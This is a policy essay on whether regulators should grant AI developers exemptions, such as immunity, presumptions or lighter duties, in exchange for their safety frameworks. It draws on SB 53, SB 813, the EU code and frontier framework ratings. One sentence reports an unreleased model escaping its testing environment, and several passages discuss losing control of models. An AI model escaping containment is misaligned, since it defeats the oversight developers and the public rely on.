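# How much weight regulators should give AI developers' own safety commitments when granting exemptions

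## Safety frameworks, exemptions and what cannot be checked

Many frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish a safety framework that sets out how they assess severe risks from their models and what they will do to limit those risks. These frameworks began as voluntary statements, but legislators have started to build on them, and some developers have asked for relief in exchange for the commitments they have made. Relief can mean any lighter legal treatment, such as immunity, a presumption of compliance, fewer inspections, less paperwork or a smaller fine. A regulator who receives such a request has to decide how far to trust the company's account of itself, much of which no outsider can check.

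OpenAI made an unusually plain request for this kind of exemption on 11 August 2025, while the California legislature was considering SB 53, a frontier safety bill. In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), the company's chief global affairs officer asked California to treat a frontier developer as compliant with state requirements once it had either signed a parallel framework, such as the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, or entered into a safety agreement with a relevant US federal agency.

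OpenAI offered California little new in return. It had announced the week before that it would sign the EU code, and it had already committed to evaluations with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body. It added only that it "would be excited to consider being the first to sign" a "California Approach" that reinforced those same standards.

Both of Lehane's reasons still have some merit. He wrote that overlapping state, federal and European rules waste effort, and that a state cannot run tests that depend on sensitive information and national security expertise. If a developer already files a risk assessment with the EU, filing a second copy with California may add cost but very little safety.

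A developer would have become compliant in California on the day it signed the EU code or an agreement with CAISI, and the letter contains nothing about a company that signs and then falls short. The CAISI route was also much weaker, because those agreements are voluntary and a company can leave them, while the EU code is backed by a binding statute and a regulator. Since either would have been enough, the weaker one would have set the standard. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, by the blogger nomadsvagabonds, described the proposal as a bid for a safe harbour (a rule that protects a company from liability or penalty if it meets stated conditions) and called it regulatory arbitrage, which means choosing the least demanding rules. That seems right as a description of how the rule would have worked, but it is perhaps too confident about what OpenAI wanted, since a company can dislike duplicate paperwork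 and still take safety seriously.

### What a safety framework contains

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed the idea of a safety framework in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. A typical framework names dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or automating cyberattacks, and sets thresholds for them. It describes the tests that show whether a model has crossed a threshold, and when the company runs them. It lists safeguards for released models and security measures for the model's weights, the numerical parameters that a thief would need to run a copy. It also sets out arrangements for oversight and for revising the document.

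The published frameworks vary considerably in what they commit companies to. By METR's count, all twelve cover safeguards for released models, some form of accountability, and updates. Only nine set capability thresholds. Nine state conditions for withholding a release, and eight state conditions for halting a model's development. A quarter therefore contain no commitment to withhold a release, which is presumably the commitment a regulator would care about most.

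The more demanding frameworks centre on if-then commitments, in which the developer promises that if a model reaches capability X, it will apply safeguard Y or not release the model. For example, version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which METR quotes, sets a "High" threshold for biology and chemistry. A model reaches it by giving a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what the novice could have done with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI commits to not deploying such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model crosses the higher "Critical" threshold if, for example, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI then commits to applying safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the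 model.

To keep this commitment, OpenAI has to test the model hard enough to find out what it can really do, compare the result with the threshold, choose safeguards, measure how well they work, and judge whether the remaining risk is small enough. Company staff make each of these judgements, and a regulator who reads the framework can see the rule but not how staff applied it.

### Fact, conduct and motive

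Suppose a developer tells a regulator that it tested its new model and found it below the biological threshold, that it will hold back any later model that crosses the threshold, and that it adopted this rule because it takes the danger seriously. The regulator may be unable to verify any of these claims today, for quite different reasons in each case.

A regulator with enough access can settle whether a developer ran the test, because the evidence already exists in logs, in employees' memories and in the model itself, which someone else could test again. Getting enough access is hard in practice, because an assessor needs to see how the company tested as well as what it found. A half-hearted test can produce reassuring results even when the model is dangerous, and only seven of the twelve frameworks that METR compared include an intention to draw out a model's full capabilities during evaluation.

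An inspector who read every document on a developer's premises could still only predict whether the developer will hold back a profitable model, because the situation has not happened yet. When it does, the company will have a finished and very expensive model, perhaps a rival about to launch, and a test result that some of its own staff will want to interpret generously. The company itself may not know what it will decide, because the people who wrote the framework may have left by then and nobody can say in advance what the company would have to give up to keep its promise.

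A company's past behaviour and the wording of its promise can both inform a forecast, but company positions can change a lot in a year, sometimes in the direction a regulator would like. Alex Goryachev reports on his personal site that in August 2026, after one of its unreleased models got out of its testing environment, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed a year earlier. A forecast of OpenAI's stance based on the Lehane letter would have been wrong.

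A regulator does not need to predict whether a developer will keep a promise if it can compel the developer to do so. If the fine for breaking the promise is large enough, the developer will keep it whatever it privately intended. This is often the better course, but any exemption the regulator then grants rests on the fine, because the promise itself has not been verified.

The remaining question is whether the company sincerely holds the intention it declares. Sincerity should matter to the regulator's decision only as evidence of how the company will act. Suppose one developer's founders believe every word of their safety framework, but the company has a single product and enough cash for only a few months. If its next model crossed the framework's threshold, the company would persuade itself to release it anyway. A second developer adopted its framework for publicity, but its largest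 customers have written the same thresholds into their contracts, so it would hold the model back. A regulator worried about biological weapons should prefer the second developer.

A company's sincerity may be decent evidence of how it will behave. No safety framework anticipates every case, and in the cases it doesn't cover, a company that cares about the danger will probably do more than one that was only complying. This is the best argument for asking about sincerity, but it treats sincerity only as a way to predict what the company will do.

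Developers tend to make the three claims together, as Lehane's letter does. The evaluations with CAISI could establish what OpenAI's models can do now. The signature on the EU code was a statement about future conduct. Lehane also described OpenAI as "a non-profit dedicated to building AI that benefits all of humanity", which is a statement about motive. He asked for one form of relief based on all three.

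### From voluntary commitments to law

In 2023, fifteen companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration on safety, security and trust. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the fact sheet that announced the first of them, described them as a step towards an executive order and bipartisan legislation. Apple signed in July 2024, according to the White House (2024). At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks setting out further commitments, and four more joined later. This agreement was only partly kept, as METR counted twelve published frameworks at the end of 2025, against twenty companies that had agreed.

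In 2025, the EU issued its code as a way for developers to meet duties they already had under the AI Act. In California, Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. He signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, seven weeks after OpenAI's letter, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Newsom's signing statement, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, referred to "the absence of a comprehensive federal framework". That absence made it harder to justify the proposal that California should defer to federal agreements.

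The federal government has since acted, but has taken a voluntary approach. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). According to Hürriyet Daily News, he did so out of concern over Mythos, a model that its developer, Anthropic, had kept from the public because it could expose vulnerabilities in computer systems. The order gave federal agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models and a voluntary scheme for developers. In the classified process, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under the voluntary scheme, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing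 it to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners.

The actual wording puts the government's window earlier than some press accounts did, which described it as access before public release. The difference is large for a model like Mythos. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was already sharing it with a small group of technology companies and banks, and added another 150 organisations on the day of the order.

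The order sets a maximum of thirty days but no minimum. Hürriyet Daily News reported that an earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days and that the companies had pushed for 14. The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance requirement. So the NSA may learn that a model is dangerous, but the order gives it no power to stop the release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the order "gets the balance right". Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety advocacy group, welcomed it but said that government needs the power to block unacceptably dangerous systems. Under the scheme, officials can learn something about what a model can do now, in one domain, if the developer chooses to take part, but the developer still decides whether to release it.

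Joining the order's scheme would arguably count as a safety agreement with a federal agency. Under the terms Lehane suggested in OpenAI's 2025 proposal, a developer could then have satisfied California's law by letting the NSA examine its model's hacking abilities, even though the law also covers biological weapons and models that escape their developer's control.

On 29 September 2026 six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) joined Trump in signing a White House accord on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", but it came with no enforcement mechanism (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the text as saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. Federal legislation was therefore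 still only a possible next step, three years after the first White House commitments.

Meanwhile, the duties from which a developer might want relief are growing. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, points to a New York law that takes effect in January 2027 and to annual independent audits in Illinois from 2028. No federal statute overrides such state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), but developers and members of Congress have drafted bills that would. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes Anthropic's bill, which would displace some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and would in exchange require evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce to review each large developer regularly. Anthropic is still requesting relief from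 state law, but its bill would make developers submit to a statute and to outside review, whereas OpenAI's letter asked only for a signature.

Outside reviewers can check a developer's claims about what it has already done, but they cannot establish what it will do when a safeguard would prevent a release, or why it made the commitment. Regulators therefore have to decide how much relief, if any, to base on a developer's assurances about its future conduct and motives.

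## Choosing what a commitment can earn

A regulator who cannot tell whether a developer will keep a commitment can still limit the harm from a broken one by limiting the exemption granted in return. Exemptions range from immunity from lawsuits, which is a lot to give for a promise, to permission to file one report instead of two, which is usually very little. California's legislators tried several levels of relief within this range in successive versions of one bill, SB 813. The March 2025 version came close to granting immunity, but the version that became law in September 2026 offered hardly any relief.

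### What each form of relief gives away

Suppose a criminal uses a developer's model to shut down a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues the developer for negligence. The hospital has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, meaning the care a sensible company would have taken in its place, and that this failure caused the damage.

If the developer has immunity, the hospital loses regardless of the evidence. An affirmative defence is a fact that, if the developer proves it, defeats the claim even when everything the hospital alleges is true. The defence is hard to earn if the developer must have fixed the fault within a day, for example. But if holding a certificate is enough, the developer only has to produce the certificate, and the defence comes close to immunity.

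Under a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, the court assumes the developer was careful unless the hospital brings evidence that it was not. How much this protects the developer depends on how much evidence the law demands. A claimant in a negligence case has to prove carelessness anyway, so a presumption that any decent contrary evidence can rebut changes little. If only overwhelming proof could rebut it, the developer would be nearly immune, particularly because most of the relevant evidence is on its own servers.

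A weaker rule makes the commitment, or an audit of it, admissible evidence. The developer can show it to the jury, the hospital can point out that the auditor looked at the wrong risk or finished two years before the attack, and the jury decides how much weight to give the audit.

Smaller fines and lighter paperwork affect a company's dealings with the regulator but don't change the hospital's claim. A discount on a fine applies only after the regulator has established a violation, and by then it knows far more about how the company behaved than it did when the company made its promise. Lighter paperwork lets a company skip some reports or submit one it wrote for another authority.

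| Form of relief | What the developer gains | Who loses if the commitment was empty | How easily the state can take it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity, or a defence that needs only a certificate | It wins the lawsuit | Injured people | With difficulty, and usually not for injuries that have already happened |
| Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care | A head start in court | Injured people who cannot get at the evidence | A court can set it aside in a particular case |
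| Admissible evidence | An argument for the jury | Few people, unless the jury gives it too much weight | There is little to take back |
| Smaller fine | Money, after a violation | The public, through weaker deterrence | The regulator can refuse the discount |
| Lighter paperwork | Staff time | The regulator, who learns less | Easily, once the regulator notices a problem |

Duplicate paperwork is the safest requirement for a regulator to waive. Waiving an incident report that no other authority receives is riskier, because the regulator may need that report to find out that a developer has broken its commitment. Without it, the regulator can still withdraw the exemption but may never learn that it has reason to.

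### How SB 813 lost its shield

According to the drafts collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the bill began in February 2025 as a measure about how long occupational therapists must keep patient records. On 26 March its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the whole text. The new text required California's attorney general to designate private bodies, called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would be an affirmative defence against any claim except one of intentional misconduct.

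In *SB 813* (2025), Senate Judiciary Committee staff called this "near total immunity" and noted that it would protect anyone who used a certified product, as well as the developer. In their example, a company buys certified software for its self-driving cars, sees serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. When one of the cars kills a pedestrian, the family can recover nothing from the company or the software's developer. Staff concluded that the exception for intentional misconduct would also give companies a reason not to examine the certified products they used, since it is very hard to prove intent against a company that never looked for problems.

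The certificate only had to be valid when the injury occurred. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy and two other advocacy groups pointed out that a developer would keep its protection even if the attorney general was already acting against the certifier or the certifier had begun to decertify the developer. Once those procedures were complete, the state could have withdrawn the protection for future injuries, but not for earlier ones.

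Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the bill, hoped to become one of these certifiers. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Fathom estimated that only a handful of bodies, including itself, had the necessary expertise. Fathom therefore stood to gain from a clause that would have made certificates extremely valuable. Its arguments may still have been sincere, because people who believe that AI needs expert certifiers will often want to do the certifying. Committee staff also expected certifiers to compete for clients by lowering their standards, with little to stop them. The bill required the attorney general to designate at least one certifier and did not let the attorney general change a certifier's plan.

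McNerney agreed to a weaker clause, and the committee passed the bill by ten votes to none on 29 April 2025. In the text of 1 May, certification created a rebuttable presumption that the developer had exercised reasonable care. The clause no longer protected companies that bought and used the product, and a claimant could overcome the presumption with "admissible evidence the court finds contrary to the presumption". Read literally, that is an easy standard to meet, and the hospital in the earlier example would have had to meet a similar one even without the presumption. The clause would probably have mattered most before trial, when a claimant who has little money and can't see the developer's records must decide whether suing is worth it.

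The bill then stalled in the Senate Appropriations Committee. When McNerney revived it in January 2026, he had removed the liability clause and kept only a state commission that would designate the certifiers, now renamed independent verification organizations (IVOs). TechNet, a technology trade association, objected that the scheme "lacks clear incentives and sufficient guardrails", according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). TechNet had also opposed the version with near-total immunity, so more liability relief might not have gained its support.

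A clause on lawsuits returned in a much milder form on 2 July 2026 and remained in the law that Newsom signed on 9 September. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the fact that someone has performed an audit under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system.

This gives developers very little they did not already have. Consumer Attorneys of California, an association of lawyers that opposed the bill, wrote in 2025 that a company could already argue in court that it had met its duty of care by following a certifier's standards. The new clause may avoid a dispute over whether the jury should hear about an audit, and it makes clear that the audit does not settle the case.

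The clause is also less one-sided than most relief. If an audit is relevant, a claimant may be able to use a bad one against the developer, or ask why a developer that could have had an audit did not get one. CalMatters reports that the Business Software Alliance, another trade association, opposed the final bill partly because it might turn voluntary audits into "a de facto expectation". That is an attraction for a regulator who wants developers to submit to audits, because the clause gives developers some reason to take part while the state gives up almost nothing.

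An audit may show a jury that a developer had proper procedures without showing whether its model was dangerous. The final text of the bill defines an AI audit as a check on the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Until 26 August, the bill defined it as a check on whether a system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. (The clause on lawsuits refers only to "an audit", so a court could read it more broadly.) Anthropic made the same distinction in its letter supporting the bill, writing that audits look at internal controls while IVOs have the expertise to assess the models themselves. But the law does not require anyone to hire an IVO, and the state has until January 2028 to publish the criteria for designating them.

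### What the EU gives its signatories

OpenAI's letter to Newsom listed the EU code as one of two routes to compliance, but signing the code gets a company less in Europe than OpenAI wanted it to get in California. The AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the few whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Signing removes none of these duties, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it has met them. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) states that companies can show compliance "by adhering to the code", with less administrative burden and more legal certainty than by other methods. The Commission also expects companies to do what they signed up to, so a signature alone is not enough.

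The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that, for companies that adhere to the code, the Commission will focus enforcement on whether they follow it, and that these companies will benefit from "increased trust". This is a mild form of relief, and it is also useful to the Commission because signing gives it a list of things to check.

The law firm Paul, Weiss described the code as a potential safe harbour because the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models) had said it would treat signatories that comply with the code as complying with the Act. The description fits if the protection depends on complying with the code, not just signing it. Under the Act, developers gain a formal presumption of conformity by following harmonised European standards. Until those standards exist, developers can use the code to demonstrate compliance.

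The EU came closest to rewarding a bare promise in the code's first year. The European Commission explained that, from 2 August 2025, the AI Office would assume a signatory was acting in good faith even if it had not yet carried out all its commitments, and would not accuse it of breaking the Act. The AI Office had no way of knowing whether this was true of any particular company. But the assumption carried little risk, because the Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, the same day the leniency ended. A regulator that wants to reward early signatures could reasonably copy this arrangement, in which the leniency expires automatically.

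Signatories may also pay smaller fines if they break the law. PYMNTS, a trade publication, reported that the Commission may "favourably take into account" commitments made in the code when it sets a fine. The Act allows fines on these providers of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the ceiling is €600 million, so even a modest discount could save it a lot of money. Whether the discount makes sense depends on whether the Commission rewards companies for signing the code or for following it. A company that kept nine of its ten commitments has a decent claim to leniency, but one that signed the code and then ignored it has arguably behaved worse than one that never signed, because it benefited from the Commission's trust.

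The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers told they can opt out* (2025) that the Commission had confirmed companies could sign some chapters and not others. A company that opts out of a chapter must still meet the duties that the chapter covers, but it loses the easier route to showing compliance with them.

xAI took this option. It signed the safety and security chapter only, and the European Commission notes that it must use "alternative adequate means" to show that it meets its obligations on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign at all and does not appear on the Commission's list, which names 21 full signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta therefore has to find its own way of proving that it complies, and it can expect no credit for code commitments if the Commission ever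 fines it.

Meta's refusal to sign the code makes the Commission's work somewhat less convenient but doesn't reduce its legal power. This is a large advantage over a purely voluntary scheme, such as the federal testing arrangements, under which a company that stays out has no duties. Because the code is backed by a binding law, the EU can keep the rewards for signing small.

### Companies that classify their own systems

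Another part of the AI Act grants a much larger exemption on a company's own word, although it covers products that use AI rather than frontier models themselves. The Act treats AI systems for listed sensitive uses, including hiring, credit scoring and education, as high-risk. Their providers must manage risks, keep technical documentation, design for human oversight and complete a conformity assessment before selling the system. Under Article 6(3), however, a provider may itself conclude that a listed system is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

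The provider can reach this conclusion if the system does one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepares the ground for an assessment that someone else will make.

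A tool that converts job applications into a common format could qualify for an exemption. A tool that ranks the applicants would be unlikely to, and a system that profiles individual people can never qualify.

The provider's judgment is a self-declaration, a company's own statement that it meets a standard. No official approves it in advance, yet it releases the company from most of the high-risk rules. This is tolerable, though it looks reckless by the ranking above, because the declaration is about what the system does now. Nobody has to predict what the company will do under pressure or guess why it made the declaration. The provider has to write down its assessment before it sells the system and show it to the national authorities if they ask. An authority that doubts the assessment can examine the system, reclassify it, and fine a provider that misclassified it to escape the rules.

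An authority can only do this if it knows the system exists. The Act therefore also made providers register in an EU database any systems they had judged not to be high-risk. In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping that duty as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify EU rules. The Council, which represents the member states, wanted to restore the duty, and it appears to have survived in the final text, which became law in 2026. Dropping it would have saved each company a fairly small amount of work, but authorities would have found these systems only by chance or through complaints, and a provider with a doubtful assessment might never have had to defend it.

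### Texas, Colorado and a federal override

Texas and Colorado tied relief to a framework for managing AI risks published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. The Texas law, in force since January 2026, prohibits a short list of practices, such as building an AI system intended to encourage people to harm themselves. A company can avoid liability if it discovers its own violation through testing, or through an internal review while it substantially complies with NIST's framework or a comparable one. Only the attorney general can bring a case under the law, so the defence spares the company a state penalty but leaves an injured person's other claims intact.

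Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which dealt with discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending, had a similar defence with a stricter condition. The company had to discover and cure the violation, and also be following the NIST framework or an equivalent. The legislature postponed the start of the Act to the end of June 2026, then repealed the Act that year, so there is no useful record of how the defence works in practice.

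Both defences encourage a company to look for its own mistakes, which the March 2025 version of SB 813 discouraged. Their weak point is that they refer to NIST's framework, which is voluntary guidance, largely about how an organisation should organise its risk management. A company can follow most of it and still make a poor decision about a particular model. The guidance is also so general that a court or an attorney general may find it hard to establish that a company did not substantially comply.

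Anthropic's draft federal bill would replace some state rules with regular outside reviews. Congress would grant this relief to every covered developer at once, whether or not the developer had made safety commitments of its own.

A policy framework that Anthropic published in June 2026 suggests what the outside reviews might involve. Assembly committee staff quote its main terms in an analysis reproduced by CalMatters. Developers would have six months after enactment to start engaging an independent evaluator, who would see their most capable models and an unredacted version of their latest risk report. The evaluator would then publish a review, including any disagreement with the developer's own risk estimate. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in an essay released at the same time, arguing that the government should block or reverse the release of models that fail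 safety tests.

If Congress enacted all of this, the public would give up some state duties and get federal ones that may well be stronger. But this bargain would be hard to undo. A state that found the federal reviews superficial could not bring back its own rules, and only Congress could repair the law. An override of state law is therefore about as difficult to withdraw as immunity, and a legislator should want to see strong duties in the same statute before agreeing to it, rather than accept promises to add them later.

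### The case for relief and the case against it

Supporters of relief often point first to how quickly AI changes. A group of academics and civil society experts backed SB 813 when it still offered immunity. They told the Senate Judiciary Committee that constant change makes AI hard for traditional agencies to regulate, and that independent experts could develop strong standards without holding back innovation. Fathom made a similar case in 2026, comparing IVOs to the body that sets American accounting standards.

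This argument is persuasive about who should write the standards, but it gives much less support to a defence against lawsuits, because negligence law is already very flexible. Courts ask what a reasonable company would have done given what it could have known, and the answer changes as knowledge does. The Consumer Attorneys made roughly this point in reply, and added that injured people should not lose their rights because a certifier had set poor standards.

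Developers also know more about their models than officials do. TechNet complained that SB 813 left too little room for the industry's expertise, and warned that "overly academic" approaches might concentrate on public disclosures and neglect internal testing. The final law partly addresses this complaint by putting engineers from competing AI companies into the working groups that advise the state. But developers' superior knowledge is an awkward reason to give them relief from liability, because the company that knows most about a danger is usually best placed to prevent it, and the threat of a lawsuit gives it a reason to do so.

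A more practical argument is that companies need some reason to join a voluntary scheme. The March 2025 bill opened with a finding that legal safeguards would encourage investment and greater care by reducing the risk of lawsuits. Committee staff replied that a certificate might be reward enough, since customers and government buyers would trust a certified product. Fathom itself later told legislators that an IVO's approval would give companies a market advantage. If that is right, the original defence would have rewarded companies for doing something they already had good reason to do.

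The EU's experience supports this reply only in part. More than twenty companies signed the code for fairly modest benefits, but they would have had to prove their compliance with the Act anyway, and the code was the easier way to do it. By contrast, a developer in California can decline to hire an IVO without penalty under SB 813. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy and its allies therefore urged legislators to regulate AI developers as they regulate makers of other dangerous products.

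Requiring independent audits would be the better course if such a bill could pass. In August 2026, Assembly staff listed several California bills that had proposed independent audits, including an early version of SB 53, and noted that no such requirement had yet become law in the state. Given that record, a legislator might reasonably offer some relief to get voluntary audits started. SB 813 passed by a wide margin with very little relief in it, but nobody will know before 2028 whether that is enough to persuade developers to take part.

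The strongest objection to generous relief is that immunity leaves losses with people who did nothing to cause them, as committee staff pointed out. This is true even if the scheme makes AI safer on average. A legislature could meet this objection by compensating the injured in some other way, as Congress did in 1986 when it limited lawsuits against makers of childhood vaccines and set up a no-fault compensation programme. The March 2025 version of SB 813 included no alternative form of compensation.

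Staff also argued that immunity would leave a certified company with little financial reason to look for new dangers or do more than the certifier asked. This seems right for harms like those in the committee's examples, a fatal car accident and a chatbot that encourages suicide, where a court can usually identify the victim and the company can afford to pay.

It is less clearly right for the catastrophes that safety frameworks are mostly about. A company can't lose more than it has, so a developer worth $50 billion faces the same bankruptcy whether its model causes $50 billion of damage or $5 trillion. Lawsuits also come after the harm, when compensation may mean little. For these risks, the public depends more on testing, reporting and the power to intervene before a release. A regulator may therefore weaken public protection more by waiving a test or an incident report than by granting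 a weak presumption in court, even though the waiver looks like the smaller favour.

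## Is the promise definite enough to be broken?

A regulator who grants an exemption in return for a commitment has to be able to tell when the developer has broken it. Many published commitments are worded so loosely that almost anything the company might do would fit them. One way to check is to imagine two people with the same evidence, one who admires the company and one who distrusts it. If both would have to agree that the company had broken its word, the commitment is definite. If they could keep arguing, the regulator has nothing to enforce and should give very little in return.

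Five questions usually settle the matter:

- What event triggers the commitment?
- What must the company then do?
- Who decides whether the event has happened and whether the company has done enough?
- By when must the company act?
- Who can change the commitment, and how quickly?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, quotes enough of the frameworks to try out these questions. OpenAI's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is fairly definite. It is a generational improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. People could disagree about what counts as a generation, but they would be disagreeing about something measurable. Most companies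 rely on phrases such as "meaningful uplift", which means useful help to an attacker, without stating how much help is meaningful.

The South Korean company Naver commits to testing its models every three months, or sooner if their performance has grown sixfold. Seven of the twelve companies commit to no regular schedule. OpenAI states clearly who decides: "Leadership is responsible for all final decisions, including accepting residual risks." But those leaders also have a lot to gain from a release. Google DeepMind named three internal councils in version 2 of its framework but referred only to an "appropriate governance function" in version 3, so outsiders no longer know whom to ask.

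### From a vague commitment to a testable one

xAI writes in its framework that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". It could leave a system running through a disaster without breaking this commitment, because "may" leaves it free to do nothing and it can always decide that a risk was justifiable.

Ayobami (2025), in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, objects to a similar formula, "may pause development if necessary". He proposes that a developer must apply safeguards once a model reaches a given risk level, and should not release the model if the safeguards are missing or fail to bring the risk down to "acceptable levels". The firmer verb helps, but someone still has to decide what is acceptable, and it will probably be the company. A testable version of xAI's commitment would have to settle that too, perhaps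 like this:

> Every three months, the company will test whether the public version of its model helps people without scientific training plan a biological attack. If people using the model complete at least 30% more of the planning steps than people using only a search engine, the head of safety will shut off public access within 24 hours and tell the regulator the same day. The company will restore access only after an outside evaluator has spent 20 working days attacking the new safeguards and got past them in fewer than 1% of attempts. Any change to this commitment takes effect 90 days after the company publishes it.

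The numbers are only illustrations, and specialists might want quite different ones. But a regulator could check whether the public still had access on the second day, and if it did, the company could not use the wording as an excuse.

Several of the parts already exist. Naver has its three-monthly tests, and the EU code recommends that evaluators get at least twenty business days with a model before its release, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), METR's guide for developers' staff. The 1% figure is from Stelling and colleagues' example of a measurable standard for safeguards. They found no company that had set such a standard.

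A definite commitment can still be a bad one. If the company chose a test that misses real danger, it could keep its word and leave a dangerous model online. At 29% it would not have to do anything. The regulator therefore has to judge separately whether the threshold is sensible, but it can argue about that before the company has a finished model waiting for release.

### How definite the published frameworks are

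Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI. The median was 18%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest at 8%. A company that copied the best provision on each criterion from its competitors would have scored 54%, which shows that much firmer frameworks are possible.

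These totals are a rough guide at best, and a regulator would learn more from the details behind them. Some criteria, such as whether the company has an executive in charge of risk, have little to do with how definite its promises are. The researchers deliberately chose a demanding standard, and they acknowledge that scoring involved judgement. They also disclose that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

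METR counted eight frameworks that state conditions for halting development, but few of those conditions look firm. No company scored above 50% on this criterion, and eight scored 25% or less. Most use hedges such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". OpenAI did better than most by committing to "halt further development" at its Critical threshold, but did not say whether it would also withdraw models already in use.

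Some companies' commitments depend on what competitors do. Meta's highest threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so a model that was just as dangerous as a competitor's might never reach it. Google DeepMind added a provision in version 3 that lets it justify a release by comparing the added risk with the risk from competitors' models. This is partly reasonable, because a company that holds back alone may lose customers without making anyone safer. But if every company measures itself against the others, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them. A regulator also can't tell from one company's tests whether that company has to act.

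Companies also often defer the content of a commitment by promising to develop safeguards later. Their wording tends to get vaguer as the models get more dangerous. In the version the researchers scored, Anthropic described its safeguards for less capable models in detail but gave mostly general outcomes for the next level up. OpenAI set out security measures for models at its High threshold but not for those at Critical, and G42 defined measures for releasing models at its first three levels but not at the fourth. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%.

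This is understandable, because nobody yet knows how to control the most capable future models. Still, a regulator cannot check a safeguard that does not exist, and it would be odd to grant an exemption for one now. A company can at least set a date. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes a roadmap of 19 October in which Anthropic planned a policy framework on the pace of AI research. By 15 January 2027, the date in the headline, anyone will be able to check whether Anthropic has published the framework, but until then outsiders cannot know what it will require.

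xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the study, and both weakened some commitments without clearly explaining why. In February 2025, xAI committed to notifying law enforcement immediately in some circumstances. By August it had changed this to "may notify". Google DeepMind had defined one threshold partly as AI research running at about twice its 2020–2024 rate. It replaced that figure with acceleration from "historical rates", so evaluators no longer have a number to test against.

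### What SB 53 does with a company's own words

California's SB 53 makes a company's own safety framework legally binding. The law's main requirements apply to large frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Such a developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework.

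The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, security and the risks of using its own models internally. The statute does not set any thresholds or prescribe any safeguards. A developer has to explain how it decides whether a model is too dangerous to release, but it may choose a lenient standard, which it must then follow.

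When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the other steps it took to follow the framework. An official can compare this summary with the framework and look for gaps.

The developer must review the framework at least once a year and may change it at any time. If a change is material, the developer has 30 days to publish the new version with "a justification for that modification". The statute does not require anyone's approval or any advance notice, so a developer could apparently weaken a commitment, release a model under the weaker version, and publish the change and the reasons for it a few weeks later.

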